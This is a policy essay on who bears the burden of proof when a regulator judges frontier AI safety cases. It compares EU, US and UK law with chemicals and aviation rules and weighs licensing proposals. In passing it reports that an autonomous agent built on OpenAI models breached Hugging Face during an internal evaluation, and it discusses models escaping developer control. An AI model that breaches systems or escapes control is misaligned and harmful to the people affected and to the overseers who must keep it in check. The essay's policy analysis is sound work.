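# Burden of Proof in AI Licensing: How a Regulator Decides Whether a Developer's Safety Argument Is Sufficient

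## What a licence for an AI model would involve, and what the law requires now

A licence for an AI model would be permission from a public authority, which a developer would need before training, using or releasing the model. The developer would file an argument that the model is safe enough, and an official would have to answer yes, no or not yet. Rules on the burden of proof determine which side has to convince the official, what it has to show, and who wins if doubt remains. The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

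OpenAI advocated licensing for such models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. By December 2026, none of the EU, the UK and the US had adopted a licence. They rely on lighter duties, some of which can be mistaken for a licence.

### How a licence differs from notifying, publishing and auditing

A developer fulfils a duty to notify by telling the authority what the law requires. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the report but has nothing to approve. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out these deadlines.

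SB 53 also obliges large developers to publish a safety framework, a company-wide plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it chooses what to promise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives xAI as an example. In Bullock's view, xAI complies with the California law by publishing a document that describes its practices in cursory terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI write a better one, but a licensing official could send it back.

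An audit adds an outsider who checks the developer's practices and sometimes judges whether they are adequate. The consequences of a bad audit depend on the statute and may be minor. Under a licensing regime, by contrast, the developer may not go ahead without the regulator's approval.

That last feature also separates a licence from a power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the test as a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer could release its model without permission, and the government would have to go to court to stop it.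 Under a licence, the developer would have to make the case for release.

### The safety case

The obvious document for an applicant to file is a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases are already common in nuclear power and aviation. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapt the practice to AI and divide a case into four parts:

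- Objectives: the safety requirements that the developer says it has met.
- Arguments: the chain of claims that leads from the evidence to those objectives.
- Evidence: test results, expert reports and whatever else supports the claims.
- Scope: the conditions in which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running.

The worked example is a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a set of capability "red lines". As evidence, the developer supplies evaluation results, a record of the experts who helped to set the red lines, a report from outside testers who attacked the model,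 and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities. The scope includes a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be sufficient, even for near-term systems. Their caution seems right, because developers cannot observe a one-in-ten-million event in tests, so the case depends almost entirely on the inferences from the test results to that number.

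A safety case has to end in a claim about outcomes. A developer could truthfully say "We tested the model with the best available methods" about a dangerous model, because the statement only describes a process. For the same reason, a developer cannot make its case just by showing that it followed its safety framework. The framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while the safety case concerns one of them and must also explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. If the framework allows release below some capability threshold, the developer has to defend the threshold. The reader of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

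Safety cases are widely used in other industries, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. They also report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, while critics think they create a false sense of assurance. A licensing regime built on safety cases would therefore rely on a practice whose effect on accident rates nobody has properly measured.

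### Training, internal use and release

A licence could apply at any of three stages. A training licence would come before the model exists, so the developer could argue only from earlier models, forecasts and planned safeguards. A licence for internal use would cover a model that only the developer's own staff and software agents can use. A release licence would cover giving outsiders access, whether through an online service or by publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

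Most proposals concentrate on release, but a model can cause harm before then. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A licence required only at release would not have applied. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, has a similar gap because it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties and incidents outside structured testing.

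Current law regulates internal use lightly. Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but they do not need the office's approval to continue that use.

American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that developers keep fine-tuning and updating models after release. This makes the stages hard to separate, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new application.

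### The law in December 2026

In the table, to "prove" means more than to disclose: somebody outside the company has to find the showing adequate.

| Law or policy | Must the developer prove safety before release? | To whom does it answer? | Can anyone refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In part: it must assess and reduce systemic risks, and Code signatories must justify going ahead | European AI Office | Not in advance; the Commission can act afterwards |
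| California SB 53 | No: it must publish a safety framework and follow it | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for incidents and internal-use summaries | No |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | No: similar to California, with a more detailed framework | The public; the state for incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, though it must hire an outside auditor | The public; the auditor | No |
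| US federal government | No: access for government testers is voluntary | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No licensing power, though the government used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No: there is no frontier AI statute | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No |

The EU comes closest to asking for proof. Its safety rules apply to any company that trained a model deployed in the EU using at least 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), unless the AI Office grants a waiver. One way to comply is to follow the Code of Practice, which, as published in 2025, commits signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why they judge its risks acceptable. Kodama and Chen note that the Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, except where the new model is "similarly safe or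 safer". A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, which the Commission assesses. This process resembles a licence application, but the developer does not have to wait for approval. The Commission's enforcement powers, which date from August 2026, include demanding information and, under the Act as adopted in 2024, requesting that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

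The American state laws have a different rationale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk practices and disclosing the evidence behind them, and government bodies checking the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a serious argument against fixing detailed technical rules now, but it has less force against requiring a safety case, which leaves the developer free to choose its methods. It also leaves open what an official should do about a disclosure that looks alarming.

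President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing and expressly did not authorise licensing. Since October, the president's new AI task force has told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these measures gives an official the power to refuse approval for a model.

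### The Great American AI Act and its rivals

The most detailed federal proposal of 2026 would not create that power either. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and model cards (documents describing a model's abilities, limits and test results) and report serious incidents. Private auditors, who would need a licence, would review whether the developers' precautions were adequate. Developers could release their models without government approval, as American Action Forum says.

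Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks and model cards, so officials could demand more than a document as thin as xAI's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. But Bullock finds it unclear whether the developer would have to act if the auditor judged its precautions inadequate, so a model might be released even after an auditor concluded that its developer had not shown it was safe.

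Bullock still considers the draft the best federal framework proposed up to that point. His main objection is to its three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Obernolte introduced a narrower version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), noted that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

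The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes much closer to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A model could therefore be released without a completed review if the agency was slow or understaffed.

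Other bills would add emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The SAFE AI Act, so far only an outline, would combine mandatory safety frameworks with "targeted emergency authority", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and are likely to press for rules on frontier models, but a Republican is in the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

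### What the word "sufficient" hides

Representative Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Few people would disagree with that principle, but they do disagree once someone has to judge whether a company has met it. A regulator has to settle several questions at once to call a safety argument sufficient.

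The first question is who has to prove the case. Under the American AI Security Act, the developer must open its model to reviewers, but if no review is completed within 60 days, it could release the model without having convinced anyone. The second question is what the developer has to prove. It might have to show that a disaster is very unlikely, that the model lacks some dangerous ability, or that the safeguards around it work, and a model could pass one of these tests and fail another. The third is how strong the proof must be. Two officials could read the same file and reach opposite decisions if one has to find safety more likely than not and the other has to be nearly certain. Officials also have to decide what counts as evidence, including whether the developer's own tests are enough, how much an outside team can learn in a few weeks, and how much a failure to find danger can show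 about a model that millions of people will then try to misuse.

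## Who has to prove the case

If a developer's test results show nothing alarming but cover only some of the ways people could misuse the model, the official reviewing them may still be unsure whether it is safe. The official has to decide anyway, and the decision may depend more on which side has the legal burden of proof than on the test results.

### Two burdens and a default

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the official to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the official, so the party who bears it loses if doubt remains. The developer in this example has met the burden of production, but the official is still unsure, so the developer gets its licence only if the regulator bears the burden of persuasion.

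The default outcome is whether the developer may release the model if nobody proves anything. The burden of persuasion usually determines the default, but a deadline can override it. Even if a statute required developers to convince a regulator, a deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act would resolve doubts in their favour whenever the regulator lacked the staff to decide in time.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act, at 5 USC 556(d), places the burden of proof in a formal agency hearing on the proponent of a rule or order, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Act treats a licensing decision as an order, so the proponent would be the developer when it applies for a licence and the agency when it seeks to take away an existing one.

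In Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries (1994), the Supreme Court held that "burden of proof" in the Act means the burden of persuasion. The Department of Labor had used a "true doubt" rule for coal miners' black lung benefit claims, under which the miner won if the evidence for and against a claim was evenly balanced. The Court struck the rule down, so miners now lost in those cases.

An AI statute should not rely on this rule, because it applies only to formal, trial-like hearings, and agencies make many licensing decisions without one. It would be safer for the statute to specify who loses when the evidence is unclear.

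A law can also split the burden. Under section 40 of the UK's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of failing to do everything "reasonably practicable" for safety has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The prosecution still has to prove the rest of the offence, including that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. The Court of Appeal upheld this split in R v Davies (2002), partly because the employer is the one who knows what precautions it could have taken. An AI regulator could divide the burden in a similar way, although section 40 applies in criminal trials after something has gone wrong, not in licensing. The regulator might have to show that a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

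### What happened when chemicals law changed its default

Industrial chemicals are a useful test of how much the default matters, because the United States and the EU chose different defaults for similar products and the United States later changed its own.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical already on the market only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and exposure was substantial. For a chemical without heavy exposure, the agency therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would provide more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already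 on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979.

Restricting a chemical was harder still. In the law's first four decades, the EPA used its main power over existing chemicals against only five substances or groups of substances. One was asbestos. The agency issued a ban in 1989 after about ten years of work. But the EPA bore the burden of persuasion, and a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would fail.

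A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started manufacturing a new chemical, and it could begin if the agency did nothing. It did not have to run safety tests first. The GAO reported that only about 15% of the notices contained any health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to test, because the results might give the agency grounds to intervene and skipping the tests usually did the company no harm.

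Congress reversed this default in 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on each new chemical before manufacturing begins. If it lacks the information for a reasoned evaluation, it must impose the restrictions needed to guard against an unreasonable risk. If it misses its deadline, it refunds the company's fee, but the company still has to wait for the finding. The amendments also let the EPA order tests needed for a review without first finding a risk.

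In 2024 alone, the EPA issued final restrictions on five existing substances, as many as in the law's first 40 years, although companies challenged some of them in court. The change in the burden of proof does not explain all of this increase, because the same amendments also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. They also removed the EPA's duty to choose the least burdensome restriction, a duty that had defeated the asbestos ban.

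The EU's 2006 REACH regulation has a simpler principle, "No data, no market", which is the title of its Article 5. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance per year has to register it, with safety data, before selling it. Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances. This number is not directly comparable with the EPA's 200, because a registration can rely on old data and regulators have found gaps in many of the files. Even so, the EPA's approach would probably never have produced data on that scale.

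REACH mostly shifts the burden of production. A company can register a substance without the authorities agreeing that it is safe, and authorities who want to restrict it generally have to show an unacceptable risk. The EU's list of restrictions has around 70 entries, many carried over from older laws. Companies have to apply for authorisation and make the case for continued use only for certain especially hazardous substances.

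Frontier AI developers already test their models without a legal order, so the parallel with the old American chemicals law is not exact. But if unclear evidence leads to release, a developer has little reason to pay for an experiment that would resolve the doubt. This probably matters most for tests that are expensive or likely to embarrass the company.

### The case for making developers prove it

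*Shifting the burden of proof*, a blog post from the 2023 debate over model testing, criticised a habit among evaluators of assuming that a model is safe when they fail to find evidence of danger. The post proposed that developers should supply evidence of safety and that a government body, or one with government approval, should review it. Drug companies already work under a rule of this kind. A full version of the argument has four premises:

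1. Developers know more about their models than anyone else does.
2. They gain from release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong.
3. They can produce the evidence most cheaply.
4. Some of the harms cannot be undone.

Developers know more about their models than a regulator does, including what went into training, which tests they ran and which they skipped. A regulator that relied on public access could not have examined the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach. *Shifting the burden of proof* adds that independent auditors will probably have less money, less expertise and worse access to the newest models.

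One objection is that a developer can know more than anyone else about a model and still be unable to prove that it will never do something dangerous, because testers can try thousands of prompts without trying the one that triggers it. The post suggests that evaluations may never become good enough to catch nearly all the risks, and it concedes that nobody has a concrete account of what evidence would establish safety. It treats this as a reason for caution. But if tests cannot reliably find danger, developers cannot use them to prove safety either, and a licence that requires such proof amounts to a ban.

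A regulator can ask for evidence of something specific, such as that a model cannot help a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen. It need not ask for proof that the model will never cause harm, just as drug companies do not have to prove that a drug will never hurt anyone. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) supports a licensing scheme but lists two obstacles: specifying a complete set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments for each one. Anyone who wants developers to bear the burden of persuasion has to say how they could meet it, because a burden that no developer can meet amounts to a ban.

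Salvador starts from the premise that developers gain from release, and recounts the case that led to American drug approval. In 1937, the S.E. Massengill company checked a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress passed a law that required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to reject a drug.

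However, the public also gains from release, and delay can do harm. Delaying a useful drug can kill patients just as approving a poisonous one can, but the patients who die waiting are much harder to identify, so regulators tend to hear less about that kind of mistake. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the same AI abilities can speed up drug discovery and help attackers develop dangerous viruses. Delay could also let a less careful rival take the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

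The strength of this objection depends on the length of the delay. Amodei also says that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If a leading developer can accept that delay voluntarily, a review of a few weeks is unlikely to be ruinous, though one with no end date could be. The relative harm of wrongly refusing and wrongly allowing a model also affects how much proof to demand, which is a separate question from who must supply it.

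Comparing budgets seems to support the premise that developers can produce safety evidence more easily than the government can. An early draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would regulate companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development or earn more than $500 million a year from AI. A company at the spending threshold would spend about ten times CAISI's budget on that research and development, and it would also have the model, the computers and the people who built the model.

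But evidence that costs OpenAI little may be expensive for a newcomer, so putting the burden of proof on developers could protect incumbents. Khan compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would give its own associates control of the industry. That motive is hard to prove, and proving it would not settle whether the rules are good. Khan makes the narrower and more useful point that the effect on competition depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

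A high threshold would exempt most startups. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that grew out of the Obernolte and Trahan draft, limits its outside safety assessments to developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. This protects newcomers, but a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would escape the assessment.

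The last premise is that some harms cannot be undone. A developer cannot recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them, and compensation does little for the victims of a pandemic. *Shifting the burden of proof* weighs the possible permanent disempowerment or destruction of humanity against the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades earlier. This comparison will be less persuasive to readers who think such a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, but even much smaller disasters would be irreversible for the people they harm.

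Concentrated power can also be hard to undo. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing body because it would give one institution too much power over a general-purpose technology. Unlike a drug regulator, an AI regulator could affect what people in nearly every profession can do with a computer. Ball's own draft statute leaves much more to the developer, whose written safety policy sets the criteria for pausing training or deployment. Khan, who does not oppose regulation, also sees legitimate value in not placing "a single government censor" between a company and release.

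This is probably the most serious objection, because putting the burden of persuasion on the developer makes abuse easier. An official who has to prove danger must point to some evidence, whereas one who only has to remain unconvinced could turn down a company the government dislikes and give hardly any reason. The US government has already clashed with a developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Written reasons, equal treatment of similar models and a fast appeal would reduce the risk of abuse, though a court may be reluctant to overrule an agency on a technical judgment.

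The premises about knowledge and cost are good reasons to make developers produce the evidence, but much weaker reasons to rule against them whenever doubt remains. The argument for ruling against them rests mainly on the possibility of irreversible harm, so it is most convincing for models that could plausibly cause such harm and least convincing for a modest update to a model that millions of people already use.

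### Who loses under each AI proposal

Most of the AI proposals contain some duty to test and some role for the government, but they differ in what happens when the test results are unclear. The 2023 post and Salvador would keep the model off the market. So would *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by the campaign group ControlAI that proposes a British licensing regime. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 and Anthropic's framework of the same month and draft bill of October would generally let the developer go ahead.

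| Proposal | What the developer has to provide | Result if the evidence stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| *Shifting the burden of proof* | Evidence of safety for a government or government-approved reviewer | No release |
| ControlAI | A robust safety case | No development or deployment |
| Salvador | Experiments showing that the model meets each requirement | No release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Access for a government evaluation, and a public response to the findings | Release |
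| Anthropic's framework | Safety reports and an independent evaluation | Release, if the reports and evaluation are adequate |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, published findings and periodic independent evaluations | Release |

Salvador modelled the scheme on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above some large threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. The regulator would then check the results. An inconclusive experiment would leave a requirement unmet, so the developer would have to do more work or give up on release.

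ControlAI's brief would require developers to get a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It would also prohibit any system, even a smaller one, for which nobody can make a robust safety case about "capabilities of concern". But developers who build applications on a licensed model would get automatic approval if they did not significantly upgrade its capabilities. This seems sensible for small changes, but approval would then depend on whether a change is significant, and the brief does not say who has to prove that.

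OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the agency has the expertise and staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a model. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

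A missed deadline matters less than it seems to, because the developer could go ahead even if CAISI finished its evaluation and reported serious dangers. The blueprint in effect gives the government a burden of production, but nobody has the power to act on the result. Khan accepts that publicity and later liability may be enough for most risks, but she calls this the weakest point in the design for catastrophic ones, since liability could not undo a catastrophe. She suggests a time-limited extension when CAISI is late, instead of automatic permission. That would help if the agency were overworked, but a developer could still ignore the finished evaluation.

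Anthropic's June framework is harder to classify because it offers legislators a menu. Under one option, a government agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

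Three of these violations concern missing or poor evidence, so the developer does bear a burden of production. An agency could fine the developer or prohibit it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. This is much better than a regime where a company benefits from not looking for risks. But the remaining violation applies only if somebody has found significant risk. So if a competent evaluator had ample time and access and still could not tell whether the model was dangerous, none of the four would apply.

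The framework also includes an optional limit called "cabined discretion", under which the agency could act only on the listed violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. If the evaluator thought a model was acceptable but government specialists with classified knowledge of weapons programmes disagreed, the agency could not act on the specialists' opinion alone. The limit is meant to prevent the political abuse that worries critics of licensing, but it would leave the final judgment of risk to the developer and its evaluator.

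Khan describes the framework as an aviation-style regime in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail, but it is somewhat less strict than aviation certification. A new type of aircraft needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Anthropic would instead require a public report when a company releases a significantly more capable model and a broader risk report every six months, with an independent evaluator reviewing the latest one. A model could therefore be in use for some time before the agency had anything to act on.

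The FRONTIER Act would place a burden of proof on licensed outside assessors. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame. Assessors would therefore have good reason to record their doubts. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an assessor might have to accept a model it considered risky if it also believed the model to be very useful.

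### The trigger in Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, which it had obtained. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. But according to press accounts, the bill's power to block a model is narrower than the one the framework would allow.

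The danger would have to be imminent as well as meet the $1 billion or 50-person threshold, and the imminence requirement could exclude many dangers. For example, a model might give a terrorist group most of the help it needs for a biological attack that would take two years to prepare. It is unclear whether that danger is imminent on the day of release or only when the group is nearly ready. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which does not settle the question. A court that took the ordinary meaning of "imminent" might well decide that the government had acted too soon.

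The June framework covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also covered automated research and development, because AI systems that speed up AI research could make the other dangers worse. The reported trigger leaves out that last category, so it might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because it could build a more dangerous successor.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* gives the fullest account of the bill's procedure. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would periodically assess the company and its models. An evaluator that identified an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. If Commerce officials agreed, they would have to go to a federal judge in Washington, DC. No other federal agency or officer could suspend the model's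 development, deployment or internal use.

The bill appears to require two findings of danger, first from the Commerce Department and then from a judge. The government would ordinarily bear the burden of persuasion because it is asking the court for an order.

Suppose an evaluator reports that it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, and that it did not have time to run the experiment that would settle the question. Under the June framework, the lack of time could itself be a violation, and an agency with the full set of remedies could prohibit further deployments until the developer corrected it. Under the draft bill as the press describes it, the evaluator would not have identified an imminent risk, so the 72-hour duty would not apply and Commerce would have little evidence to show a judge. An inadequate evaluation is not among the reported grounds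 for blocking a model, though the bill might punish it in some other way.

Like the old American chemicals law, the bill would require the government to show danger before it could intervene. But it improves on that law by requiring tests of every covered frontier model, so officials would not need evidence of danger to get a model tested.

CNA reported that Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who assessed the Great American AI Act, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's bill is defensible as an emergency measure. Judges are a sensible check on officials who want to shut down a company's main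 product, particularly if the company has quarrelled with the administration. But the bill cannot replace a licence, because it leaves every unclear case to the developer.

### Amodei's November essay

Six weeks later, in an essay of 30 November, Amodei went further than the draft bill and proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. According to Hot Air's summary, the government could block training and internal use, as well as release, if the risk were unacceptable, subject to a defined administrative process.

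The "unacceptable" test in Amodei's essay is broader than the reported draft's "imminent" test, and the essay's administrative process suggests that an agency might act without first persuading a judge. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, whereas the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic may have changed its position, or the essay may describe what Amodei would like while the draft reflects what he thinks Congress would pass.

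A government still seems to need a finding of unacceptable risk to block a model on that ground. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but asks who would decide what they must contain and whether they are good enough. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. A developer required to write a report bears only a burden of production if nobody has the authority to reject the report as unconvincing.

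Two ideas from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would treat the burden of proof differently. One is a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Nobody would have to prove anything during the wait, and the company could proceed when it ended unless another rule stopped it. The other, as Common Dreams describes it, is a set of safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further. If a company had to show that it had met them, it could not proceed to its next model while doubt remained, and the proposal would be close to a licence.

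## What has to be proved

A company could show that it had met Amodei's safety thresholds only if somebody had written them down. The same goes for a licence. Until the regulator states the safety requirement, meaning the claim about risk, capability or safeguards that the developer has to show is true, an official has no basis for calling the developer's argument sufficient. A requirement can take four forms:

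- A limit on absolute risk caps the chance of a given harm, whatever other tools exist.
- A limit on marginal risk caps what the model adds to the harm people can already do with available tools.
- A limit on capability rules out some dangerous ability, while a minimum for safeguards says how well the measures around the model must work.
- A required process lists steps the developer must take, such as tests and an outside review.

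### Limits on absolute risk

Aviation has the best-known numerical safety target. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) says catastrophic failure conditions should be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually read as no more than one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to the goal that all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is one in a billion hours.

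The famous figure therefore applies to a single failure condition, and the limit for the whole aircraft is 100 times looser. The method also needs a nearly complete list of the ways an aircraft can fail. No developer has such a list of the ways an AI model can be misused, and attackers will look for ways the developer missed.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE usually asks for nothing more. In between, the risk is tolerable if the employer has made it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite".

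Limits on individual risk would hardly constrain an AI model. If a model caused 1,000 deaths every year in a country of 70 million people, the average resident's annual risk would be about 1 in 70,000, well within the limit for the public. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which the risk from an industrial site is intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is likely more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, extended this to other death tolls on the assumption that an accident 20 times as deadly should be 20 times as rare, which makes the limit for 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. The guidance put the broadly acceptable level about 100 times lower, at once in 10 million years.

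Buhl and colleagues' example of an AI safety case uses the same figure, so it is not extreme by the standards of British chemical plants. But HSE's criterion covers a single site. An AI regulator would have to decide whether its limit applied to each model, each developer or the whole industry, and that choice could change the permitted risk many times over.

### As low as reasonably practicable

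A developer that faced only a numerical limit could stop improving its safeguards once it met the limit. The British duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, applies even below such a limit. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

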